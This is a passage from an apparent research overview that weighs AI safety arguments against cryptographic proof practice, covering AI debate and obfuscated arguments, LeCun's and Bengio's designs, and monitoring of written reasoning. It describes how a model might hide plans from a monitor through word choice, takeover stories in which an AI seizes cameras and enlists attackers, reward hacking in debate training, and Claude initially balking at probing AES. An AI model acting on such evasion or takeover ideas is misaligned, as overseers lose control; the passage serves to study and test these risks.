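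People can guard against this by reading the theorem, but the theorem may be long. If it also has to cover the compiler and the processor, it must describe how they behave, and somebody has to review that description. The engineers are still working on verified software for AI security, and they think the most important task is to help people state what they want and test whether the specification captures it.

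Some goals are very hard to specify. A programmer may be able to specify that a program must resist attacks, but specifying that the program must never harm another computer is much harder. As one commenter on the 2024 criticism pointed out, a series of innocent-looking messages might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover all the software the program might contact, including bugs nobody has found.

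Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier goals, such as making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials. That would be valuable, though it wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a valid password.

MIRI concluded in 2013 that proofs can increase confidence but never guarantee safety, because the specification may leave out something people care about and the proof may contain an error. It expected specifying a "friendly" AI to be much harder than specifying security, because it requires philosophy. But it also claimed that an AI system without a proof would definitely fail. That claim seems too strong, since the AES cipher has no security proof but has survived years of expert attacks.

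Anyone could check Cryspen's specification against the published standard for ML-KEM, but "harm" has no such standard. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with advanced AI helping them include everything that matters. A proof checker would reject an invalid proof, but it couldn't detect bad advice from the AI about what to specify. People would have to judge that advice like any other informal argument.

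## Safety arguments made for new AI designs

Few proposals for safer AI come with a machine-checkable proof. Supporters usually argue instead that some feature of the design or training will keep a system honest or under control. Debate, the best documented of these proposals, is a training method rather than an architecture. Its supporters stated part of their argument as a theorem and have publicly revised the argument since.

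### Debate and the difficulty of lying

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. Training rewards the system that the judge picks as the winner. They hoped that this would let people supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer. Their central premise was that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each system does best by telling the truth, and training should make both honest.

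One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Under the rules, she must say how many are in each half, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob knows there are only 10 above 50, so he challenges that figure, and Alice has to split the upper half the same way. After about seven rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For primes up to 2^100, they would need only about 100 rounds, although nobody could count those primes one by one.

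Irving and colleagues proved that, with the best possible play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. They called the result only an analogy and said experiments would have to show whether lying really is harder than refuting a lie. They also listed reasons for doubt, including that people might believe whatever they already wanted to.

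The theorem gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Bob can challenge the right half because he can count the primes in both.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They had already changed the rules to stop several kinds of cheating. Under the old rules, for example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. Under the new rules, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement.

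The researchers couldn't stop a dishonest debater from making a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no prime factors picks a number X and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to say reliably which one, round after round.

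The judge can't side with whoever insists that there must be a mistake somewhere, because the dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either, because if one step in a thousand is wrong, a single check has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano thought the number example was artificial, but they could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. To build one, they picked a relevant claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer were wrong, and argued that the claim supported the answer. They then defended that claim in the same way, and so on.

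The 2018 theorem is still true, but debaters with unlimited computing power turned out not to be a good enough model of real ones. Nobody had expected real debaters to be unlimited, and Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. They had hoped that an AI system's clever ways of representing a problem would make up the difference, but now called this overly optimistic. As with SSH, people knew about the gap before they knew that it mattered. With debate, however, one of the proposal's inventors helped to show the problem after about two years, in experiments that needed only human participants.

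### Repairing the theorem with new conditions

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debate rules under which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses vastly more. But the debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which gave up one of debate's main attractions: letting debaters focus on a small part of an enormous argument.

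The same three researchers tried again in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In this version, Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked, and in the last round a person judges a simple claim directly. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong.

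This deals with the RSA-2048 trick. Bob can say that each of Alice's two claims might be false. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't tell which of his estimates is too high. She therefore gains nothing by making an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

This requires honest arguments to meet two new conditions. Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be "stable", which means small errors in the smaller claims cause only limited errors in the conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

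Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because most of the published studies support it. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. But if only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one error is enough, so ρ is 50. When every step is necessary, ρ equals the number of steps. The analysis of strange matter at RHIC needed about 30 steps, so its ρ would be about 30.

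This is what Lakatos called lemma incorporation. Human debaters produced a counterexample, and the researchers found which assumption it violated and rewrote the theorem with explicit conditions. They also proved, as Lakatos's mathematicians usually couldn't, that only an honest Alice needs the new conditions. If a dishonest Alice makes an unstable argument, Bob can still win on average, so unstable arguments reduce debate's usefulness but not its safety.

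The repair also contained an error. In a later version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the main theorem in the first preprint, from June 2025, was wrong because it used the wrong definition of stability. Researchers who then joined the paper fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared about a year after the first.

#### What the new theorem guarantees

The corrected theorem proves only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof's method for constructing that strategy requires the true answers, so nobody can use it. Developers would have to hope that training finds an equally good strategy.

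The upper bound on the computation Bob needs also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 if q is 2 and about a billion if q is 10, and for 99 studies it would be 2^297. The theorem therefore gives a practical guarantee only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts. As with the loose reductions in cryptography, Bob may need much less computation in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this.

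*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice now says which of the smaller claims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of the claims to challenge. If Alice says that two thirds of the studies support the drug when at most half do, at least a quarter of the studies she relies on don't support it, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching a lie by picking one of them at random. If each claim splits in this way five times before a person judges it, Bob catches her at least once in 4^5, or 1,024, debates on average. With 99 claims at each split, searching every branch would take about 9.5 billion checks.

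The new guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do much better for a given problem if they treat human judgement as a black box, something that answers questions but has no structure debaters could use. Extending debate to less stable arguments will therefore require assuming more about human judgement.

#### Whether real questions have stable arguments

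*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposes new rules for debate. Commenting on the paper, Barnes admired the mathematics but said the rules don't solve the examples she had started with. She had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and the new rules mostly reject both. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

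He and Brown-Cohen point out that Alice can make an argument stable if she has enough independent pieces of evidence for each claim. But the rules include no check that the evidence is independent, and if debaters use this method, safety also depends on that independence. An argument based on ten studies that share a mistaken assumption would look stable.

The dispute is therefore about whether the important questions have stable arguments that an AI system could find, and no theorem settles that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims to a proof checker and only the fuzzier ones to a debate. They also say that developers could tell from Alice's average score whether training had worked. With ρ at 4 and five further levels, the score to look for is 1/4^6, or about 0.0002 on a scale from −1 to 1, which might be hard to distinguish from noise.

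Another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes they have the same abilities. He had worked with this assumption for years and was surprised that the paper hadn't explained it more plainly. The assumption is in the paper's mathematics, but it was stated in ordinary language only after an outsider asked.

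### Whether people can judge a debate

All these theorems assume a judge who answers simple questions correctly. The 2018 premise about lying also depends on what persuades real people.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people, using debates about technologies that few of them knew well. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. Among weaker AI judges, one model's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, and another's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could have been due to chance.

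This is an improvement, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. In the 2025 comments, Barnes wanted experimenters to ask whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats an alternative. Irving added that most experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

Style affects judges as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches with extra length, jargon, fallacies or an early framing of the case. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to show which of the four tricks worked. The researchers also kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge,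 so unselected rewrites would probably have a smaller effect. But a debater trained to win would select its tricks in much the same way.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained AI systems this way on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as judge. When the judge saw only a proposed solution, the system learned to get wrong answers accepted. When a second player criticised each solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. The system's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers.

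However, the critic had to keep to a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that in their game nobody is rewarded for fooling the judge, because both players may argue for the truth. Kenton's critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Even in the 2018 game, a player wins by convincing the judge, so telling the truth is the best strategy only if the judge is hard enough to fool.

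A developer would need more than this to show that a system is safe. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describes how one might argue that an AI researcher inside a company won't sabotage its work. The argument needs four claims:

- The system has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest.
- It stays about as honest once people are using it.
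- The company can tolerate some errors.

The theorems bear mainly on the second claim.

### LeCun's built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long shaped AI research at Meta, thinks today's language models are the wrong design. Developers train them to predict text and then adjust their behaviour with further training, called fine-tuning. LeCun (2024) said at Harvard that the systems he wants would be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He repeated the claim in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

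In LeCun's design, a "world model" predicts what would happen after each possible action, and a cost module scores the predicted results. The system then searches for the actions with the lowest total cost over time. Designers write the core of the cost module, the "intrinsic cost", which learning can't change. A second part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.

A simple case illustrates the argument. Suppose a robot fetching coffee chooses the route with the lowest penalty, which is the number of minutes the trip takes plus 1,000 if the robot bumps into anyone. Pushing through a crowd takes 2 minutes but involves bumping into someone, so the penalty is 1,002. Walking round takes 5 minutes and has a penalty of 5, so the robot walks round. Nobody had to train it with examples of good behaviour, and the rule still applies in an unfamiliar building.

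Steve Byrnes, who works full time on how to give AI systems safe motivations, objects to the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that it might lead to controllable AI, but only if somebody can specify what belongs in the intrinsic cost. In his 2022 paper, LeCun suggests hunger, pain and curiosity, along with pleasure in human company, praise and joy.

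Byrnes argues that the first three drives work against control. A system driven to avoid an empty battery has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging. Removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to stay switched on and gain power. Curiosity may also be necessary for the system to learn at all.

He doubts that the friendly drives would work either. To score them, designers would probably train a program on videos that people had rated for joy, praise, company and pain. A system could get the highest score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also find odd images that the program classifies as happy people.

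The danger grows as the AI considers more plans. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but wrongly approved by the cost module, which scores the plans. If the AI considers 100 plans, it has about a 0.01% chance of meeting such a mistake. If it considers ten million, the chance is over 99.99%, and it will choose the harmful plan if the mistaken score makes it look best. Byrnes says the AI is its own adversary in this sense, because its search can exploit the cost module's mistakes without any attack from outside.

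Byrnes had to guess how LeCun would build these drives, because the paper describes them in only a few phrases. LeCun could reasonably say he meant something else. He generally answers worries about alignment by saying that nobody "solved" turbojet safety in one go either, and that engineers make things reliable by continual refinement. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said that systems with built-in guardrails would be safe by construction, and compared the risk with that of air travel.

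This is a good answer for a household robot, since its designers can correct the intrinsic cost after it breaks a few cups. Byrnes is worried about systems more like a new intelligent species, and thinks people should stop work on such a project until they know how to make the species care about humans. The comparison with aircraft also gives reason for concern as well as reassurance, because the software failures behind modern crashes came from requirements that didn't cover some hazard, and in LeCun's design the intrinsic cost is the requirement.

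LeCun is now trying to build such systems. Fortune (2025) reported that he was raising money for a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. In March 2026, the company's *Real World. Real Intelligence* described its work as building world models that learn from cameras and other sensors and ignore unpredictable detail. The company has also promised "an emphasis on safety and reliability", according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. LeCun's own claim there is milder than before, that the new systems will be "safer and, in a way, more controllable".

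A better world model would help with some of this, since a robot that predicts collisions accurately will avoid more of them. But it wouldn't help designers decide what to write in the intrinsic cost, which is the central issue in the dispute with Byrnes.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system with no objectives in the world. It would form theories to explain what people have observed and use them to answer questions with probabilities. They argue that the danger comes from agents, systems that pursue goals by acting, and that a system that only explains and predicts need not be an agent.

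Scientist AI's designers also want to use it as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. It would combine rival theories as Ord and colleagues combined the cases of a sound and a flawed argument, so even a theory that is probably wrong could lead it to block an action. This protects people only if at least one theory predicts the harm.

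One objection is that predictions can affect what they predict. Suppose everyone trusts the system's forecasts about a bank. If the forecast is that the bank will survive, people leave their money there and it survives, but if the forecast is that it will fail, they rush to withdraw their money and it fails. Either forecast would be accurate. A system trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts might learn to give whichever forecast makes events easier to predict. It would then be steering events even though no one gave it a goal.

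To reduce the risk of agency emerging, Bengio and colleagues propose using a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world, or asking only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to a bank if nobody saw the system's forecast. They don't present these methods as proof that agency can't emerge.

The methods address what training rewards, but they don't determine how the trained system works inside. Predicting the result of a difficult experiment may require planning a long calculation, choosing subgoals and allocating effort. We could call that pursuing a goal, or we could say it is no more a goal than a chess program's search for a winning move, because it isn't directed at anything outside the calculation. The case for Scientist AI depends on the second description remaining true as the system becomes more capable.

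People could also turn the system back into an agent. If someone asks it what a brilliant strategist would do next, carries out the answer and asks again, the person and the system together pursue a goal. A supporter can fairly reply that the goal is the person's. But the guardrail has a similar problem. If it mistakenly approves one plan in a million and an agent proposes ten million, the agent will probably find a mistake, just as LeCun's planner would, so the combination could be dangerous even if the guardrail has no goals.

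### Reasoning that people can read

The safety argument for monitoring a language model's written reasoning is that the model must reason at length to carry out a complicated harmful plan, that it must do this reasoning in words, and that a monitor would recognise the plan.

For the usual kind of language model, part of this follows from the architecture. The model computes each new word by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers. Suppose it has 100 layers that each do one step. A calculation of 10,000 steps, each depending on the one before, then has to be spread over at least 100 words, which carry the intermediate results forward. If the vocabulary has 100,000 words, each word carries at most about 17 bits.

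But this shows only that the model must write something, not that it uses the words with the meaning a reader would give them. A model could in principle keep track of its place in a harmful plan by choosing between "so" and "therefore", and a short plan might not need any words. Developers could also cause the problem accidentally by training a model to write reasoning that the monitor rates well.

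Supporters can answer that a model learns to reason from human text, so it tends to use words in their ordinary sense, and that it would be unlikely to develop a private code without training that favours one. They can also alter a step in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. The dispute is about whether the text a monitor reads is the reasoning that produces the behaviour.

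A design that reasons in hidden internal states removes even the part of the safety argument that follows from the architecture. It feeds long lists of numbers back into itself instead of words, so it can take any number of steps without writing anything. The monitor's code would still run, and its tests on older models would still be valid, but they would no longer be evidence about the new model.

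This change might weaken debate less than it weakens monitoring. Irving says that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if they are similar and Bob can see her thoughts or the context she works from. A copy of the same model might understand numbers that people can't, but people would then have to trust the copy.

### Sorting the disputed steps

The table lists the main steps that critics dispute, and what kind of failure each would be if the critics are right.

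| Argument | Disputed step | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Real debaters can find any lie | Model mismatch |
| Debate (2018) | Judges favour the truth over a persuasive lie | Model mismatch |
| Debate (2025) | The first proof used the right definition of stability | Faulty proof |
| Debate (2025) | Important questions have stable arguments | Empty guarantee |
| Built-in objectives | Drives such as hunger are compatible with control | Error in the reasoning |
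| Built-in objectives | The cost module measures what people care about | Model mismatch |
| Scientist AI | A system trained only to predict has no goals | Model mismatch |
| Readable reasoning | The text is the reasoning that drives behaviour | Model mismatch |

Five of the eight are modelling claims, mostly about what should count as a goal, a harm or a reason. This fits Dai's view that the informal link between a concept and the real world is the weak point. The exact count means little, because someone else could divide the arguments differently.

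Such a list is also likely to include few errors of logic, because few of the arguments are written out in enough detail to show them. Only one argument in the table has a proof, and that proof is faulty. LeCun's case for friendly drives has a few phrases in place of steps, so nobody can find an invalid step in it. If he or Bengio wrote out their arguments as fully as Brown-Cohen and colleagues did, critics might find more errors in the reasoning.

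Some of the labels could change too. The claim "A system trained only to predict has no goals" is a model mismatch if trained systems turn out to plan and scheme. But a supporter could define "goal" so narrowly that the claim is true whatever the system does, a kind of redefinition Lakatos called monster-barring. The claim would then be an empty guarantee.

### How far the comparison with cryptography goes

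Christiano wasn't sure that alignment has an attacker the way cryptography does, and the people behind these designs disagree about it. Debate deliberately creates an opponent and tries to make it useful. LeCun treats failures as accidents when he makes his comparison with turbojets, while Byrnes thinks the system's own search will find them. Bengio hopes to build something that isn't an adversary. These views imply very different error rates in practice. For example, a cost module that is wrong about one plan in a million is excellent if plans arrive at random, but nearly useless if a planner is searching for the mistakes.

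The definitions are also much less precise than in cryptography, where researchers can say exactly what it means to break an encryption scheme. Barnes and Christiano want an AI system to "honestly tell us everything they know", and they admit that this is vague. "Controllable" and "non-agentic" are no clearer. When Dai attacked the amateur's random number generator, the attack plainly worked and the inventor gave up. But if someone showed that a small Scientist AI makes plans, its supporters could say that it was badly trained, or that planning a calculation doesn't count.

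Hardly any of these arguments has been tested in a way that could show whether it is right. AES, by contrast, has survived decades of attacks on the same cipher that people use. Nobody has built a version of LeCun's or Bengio's design as capable as the ones they have in mind, so the lack of a refutation so far is weak evidence for their arguments. Debate has been tested more, but only with people and fairly weak models.

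Even so, the history of debate is mildly encouraging. Once its supporters had written down exactly what they were assuming, other people found the wrong assumptions in one or two years, compared with the seven or eight typical for the best-known faulty proofs in cryptography. But two errors are too few to establish a trend, and this count leaves out any errors that nobody has found.

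## Ways of finding flaws earlier

Luck played a large part in finding some of the errors described so far, including those in OCB2 and HMQV. Several methods could help find such errors sooner and with less reliance on luck, but each works better on some kinds of failure than on others.

### Public competitions

In a cryptographic competition, a standards body asks for designs for a particular job, publishes the entries, and invites everyone to attack them before anyone relies on them. In July 2022 the US standards agency NIST announced a call for new digital signature schemes that would resist quantum computers, with entries due by June 2023. It accepted 40 of the 50 submissions and kept 14 of them in October 2024, according to the PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). In May 2026 it kept nine and expected the next round to take about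 two years, according to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). The whole process will last about six years if it stays on schedule.

The falling number of entries doesn't give a failure rate, because NIST also judges size and speed, and at least one of the 14 was a merger of two earlier entries. In December 2025, NIST's Yi-Kai Liu asked people to look for errors in the specifications and security proofs as well as attacks (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, 2025).

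Cryptography competitions have exposed serious flaws before anyone depended on the designs. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), several proposals in an earlier NIST competition turned out to be insecure, and one of them, SIKE, was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. AES won a similar competition, and Green (2026) notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that it has since withstood further testing, including a good deal of secret work by the US National Security Agency.

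But a competition tests a component, and people use components inside larger systems. The attacks on SSH exploited the packet format around the AES cipher, not AES itself.

AI developers could copy only part of this. The organisers would need a precise definition of a break, a version of the system that is safe to attack, and a developer willing to publish the design.

### Machine-checked security proofs

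A proof checker would probably have rejected the faulty proofs for OAEP, OCB2 and HMQV, because it requires every step to be formally justified, however clear the intuition. But it can't detect that the formal model leaves something out.

Koblitz and Menezes also doubt that a machine-made proof always proves what people think it does. In 2006 researchers reported that a theorem prover had essentially reconstructed the security proof for the full domain hash signature scheme. Koblitz compared the two proofs and found the computer's much weaker. The original works by answering the forger's requests for hash values and signatures. The computer's version had no such interaction and formalised an intuitive argument that most theorists would call merely heuristic. Both proofs lost security in proportion to the number of hash queries, but for different reasons, so a reader who compared only the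 formulas could have thought the proofs matched.

A later example concerns TLS 1.3, in a mode where the two devices already share a secret key. Researchers had studied this mode with a partly automated, machine-checked proof, with a separate automated analysis, and by hand. In March 2019, Drucker and Gueron found a reflection attack, in which an intruder sends a device's own messages back to it and the device accepts them as its partner's. They identified gaps in both the separate automated analysis and the handwritten proofs, so automating that analysis had not prevented a mistake that people also made.

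When Koblitz and Menezes last updated their paper, in 2021, they left open whether machine checking would save human effort. AI has since largely settled that it can, as the 24-day formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups shows. But the difficulty with models remains. Green writes that Lean proofs are still highly sensitive to how the theorem is worded, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert.

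### Proposing and breaking by turns

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes how he works on alignment. He proposes a way of training an AI system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the system deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to rule the proposal out, even if he doesn't expect it to come true. He compares this to how cryptographers worked before they had precise definitions of security, when they told stories about how someone might learn a secret.

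Christiano's simplest example is a system that watches the world through cameras. It learns to predict what the cameras would show after each possible action, people rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for plans that get high ratings. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than the people do. It finds a plan that takes over the cameras, in steps nobody would recognise, and then shows fake footage more attractive than any real future. He tests such a story by adding detail. For instance, the system might change some configuration files to open a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

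Working out the details of a failure story sometimes shows that it couldn't happen. Against another proposal, Christiano imagined a system that predicts human behaviour by simulating atoms, then realised that no computer could run such a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But a milder story, in which the system reasons in concepts unfamiliar to people, still worked, so he went back to improving the proposal.

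This method requires little besides researchers' time, and it can start before anyone has built anything. It can expose both bad inferences and model mismatches. Deciding which failure stories count as plausible is difficult. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling a story had to be, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until proven otherwise. Such a low standard may lead him to reject methods that would have worked. He put the chance of finding a method that survives at 25–50%, and didn't expect survival to amount to a proof. At best, he wrote, the evidence would be some convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story.

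The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked, invited outsiders to work on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of training a system to honestly answer straightforward questions it knows the answer to, such as whether somebody has tampered with a camera. Its researchers wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that for every training strategy they had thought of, they could describe a case in which the system would knowingly give bad answers. In January and February 2022 they offered prizes for new strategies. They received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. They grouped the main proposals by the counterexamples to them. Several proposals contained new tricks or counterexamples, but most explored approaches the researchers had already considered.

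This overlap may mean that few good ideas remained, or that the entrants had learned to think about the problem from the same people and had the same blind spots.

Counterexamples have also changed the Alignment Research Center's later plans. The center now hopes to estimate how often a neural network would cause a catastrophe by analysing its internal structure, without waiting for a catastrophe to show up in tests. But most cryptographers believe that any program can in principle be rewritten so that its code reveals only which outputs go with which inputs. Someone could scramble a network in the same way, and studying the finished network would then be hopeless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes watching the network during training and recording structure as it forms. This makes watching the training an explicit condition of the plan, as in lemma incorporation.

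### What AI reviewers have found

The best AI reviewers found about 70% of the planted errors in the trials described earlier. They have also found important flaws that nobody planted.

#### Guan and Yogev's preprint

In 2025 Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted *SNARGs for NP from LWE*, which seemed to achieve one of cryptography's main goals. A SNARG is a short proof that lets people check a long computation quickly. Earlier versions needed idealised hash functions, assumptions that are hard to test, or extremely inefficient techniques. Guan and Yogev claimed to need only a strong form of a standard assumption, learning with errors (LWE). LWE is roughly the assumption that nobody can efficiently solve large systems of linear equations with small random errors added to the answers.

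The scheme compresses a long proof into a digest called a shadow, which also depends on random bits. The definition required "perfect consistency", which means that if two valid proofs agree on the part that somebody inspects, their shadows must be identical for every choice of random bits. But the scheme itself gave identical shadows only with high probability.

Suppose the random bits form a 200-bit string, and one string in 2^100 gives shadows that differ. An honest user would practically never pick a bad string, but 2^100 of them exist, and an attacker needs only one. The security proof assumed that each commitment by the prover allowed only one shadow. Without that assumption, an attacker who found a bad string could prove a false statement.

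Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, describe how an internal Google model found the gap. They expected a simple request to check the proof to produce a superficial review or invented errors, so they gave the model a longer procedure:

1. Write a review that only identifies errors and suggests improvements.
2. Criticise that review, verify every derivation and look for invented problems.
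3. Write a revised review.
4. Criticise the new review too, and make sure that it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Write the final review.

They also told the model to call a proof complete only if it had verified every step, and to tag any gap or unproven assumption. They didn't publish their full instructions about rigour, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

Two other cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, checked the model's review. They confirmed that the gap was fatal to the main theorem, although the model had also raised some less relevant issues. Guan and Yogev agreed, added a note to their preprint, and helped write the account of how the model found their mistake. According to zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, Guan announced the problem a few days after the paper appeared and said they didn't know how to fix it. They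 later removed the main claim but kept some of the other results.

This error was found within a few days, while errors in well-known security proofs usually last for years. Experts might have found it quickly anyway, since a claimed breakthrough attracts careful readers. zkSecurity also asks whether the procedure works reliably on many papers and how often it raises false alarms, neither of which can be determined from a single success.

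The model could find this error by comparing two parts of the same paper. It can also look for counterexamples. In another experiment by Woodruff and colleagues, researchers gave the model a paper and asked it to solve any open question in it. The model chose a 2015 conjecture about sharing out items that arrive one at a time in random order, with each item going at once to whoever gains most from it. Roughly, the conjecture was that an extra copy of an item at the end would add no more on average than the original would if it came last. The model disproved this with a case involving only three items and two people, where the totals were 20.43 for the copy and 20.30 for the original. The counterexample was small enough to check by hand, but nobody seems to have found it in about ten years.

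#### The HAWK signature scheme

HAWK was one of the nine signature schemes that NIST kept in May 2026. Its security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in many dimensions. The designers started with a highly structured lattice and disguised it, so that an attacker would have to recognise the original shape. Anthropic says HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness.

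The attack uses a symmetry, which is a movement that leaves a lattice looking the same, as a quarter turn does with squared paper. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry would allow an attack on HAWK, but they didn't know whether this was possible. Mythos found such a symmetry. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, this cut the expected work needed to recover the secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

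HAWK-256 is a weakened version of HAWK that the designers published as a target for attackers. The attack is still impractical against the larger keys meant for real use, but those keys would have to be about twice as long to give the promised security.

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Two AI agents found the main idea together. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second worked out how to use it.

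Claude was less willing to attack AES. According to Anthropic, it wouldn't engage with the problem at first, and wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher had to tell it several times to keep looking for something new. A design's reputation can evidently discourage AI reviewers, much as it discouraged people with OCB2.

Green considers the HAWK result very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. But he says the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics, and that Claude applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone else had. He thinks checking results is now the bottleneck. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a key, but the new attack on a shortened AES can't be run in practice, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

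HAWK's designers give human reviewers more credit. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had been working towards an attack with a colleague, thinks only one modest step was missing. A person also reached similar results later the same week, though an attack is easier to find once people know one exists. Open review may therefore have been close to succeeding, but it had already taken years.

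The team withdrew HAWK from the competition. Ducas said that they had knowingly taken a risk by pushing the design towards maximum efficiency. They had a reason to do so, since NIST required any new lattice scheme to greatly outperform the existing ones or offer substantial extra security. The attack worked because the disguise was easier to undo than the designers had assumed, not because a proof contained an invalid step. HAWK therefore didn't provide its claimed security at the proposed key sizes.

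### Assumption lists and advance failure conditions

Many model mismatches begin with an assumption that nobody checked against the real system. The people making a safety argument could list every assumption, along with the part of the design that makes it true and the person who checked it.

Koblitz and Menezes describe several protocols where such a list might have helped. One proposed method for checking many signatures at once works only if part of each signature belongs to a particular mathematical group, but the method didn't check this because doing so would have taken a lot of computation. The designers wrote that they could prove the tests sound but had omitted the details "due to page limits", and other researchers broke the scheme. In another protocol, a user proves they know a secret, using numbers the other party chose. A dishonest party can learn the secret by choosing unsuitable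 numbers, and nobody knows an efficient way to check them. A list would have shown that nothing supported the assumption that the numbers were suitable.

These examples are easy to choose in hindsight, and people can list only the assumptions they notice. It may help to start with the real system instead and check where each of its components appears in the model. For SSH, this would have shown that the model left out the length field.

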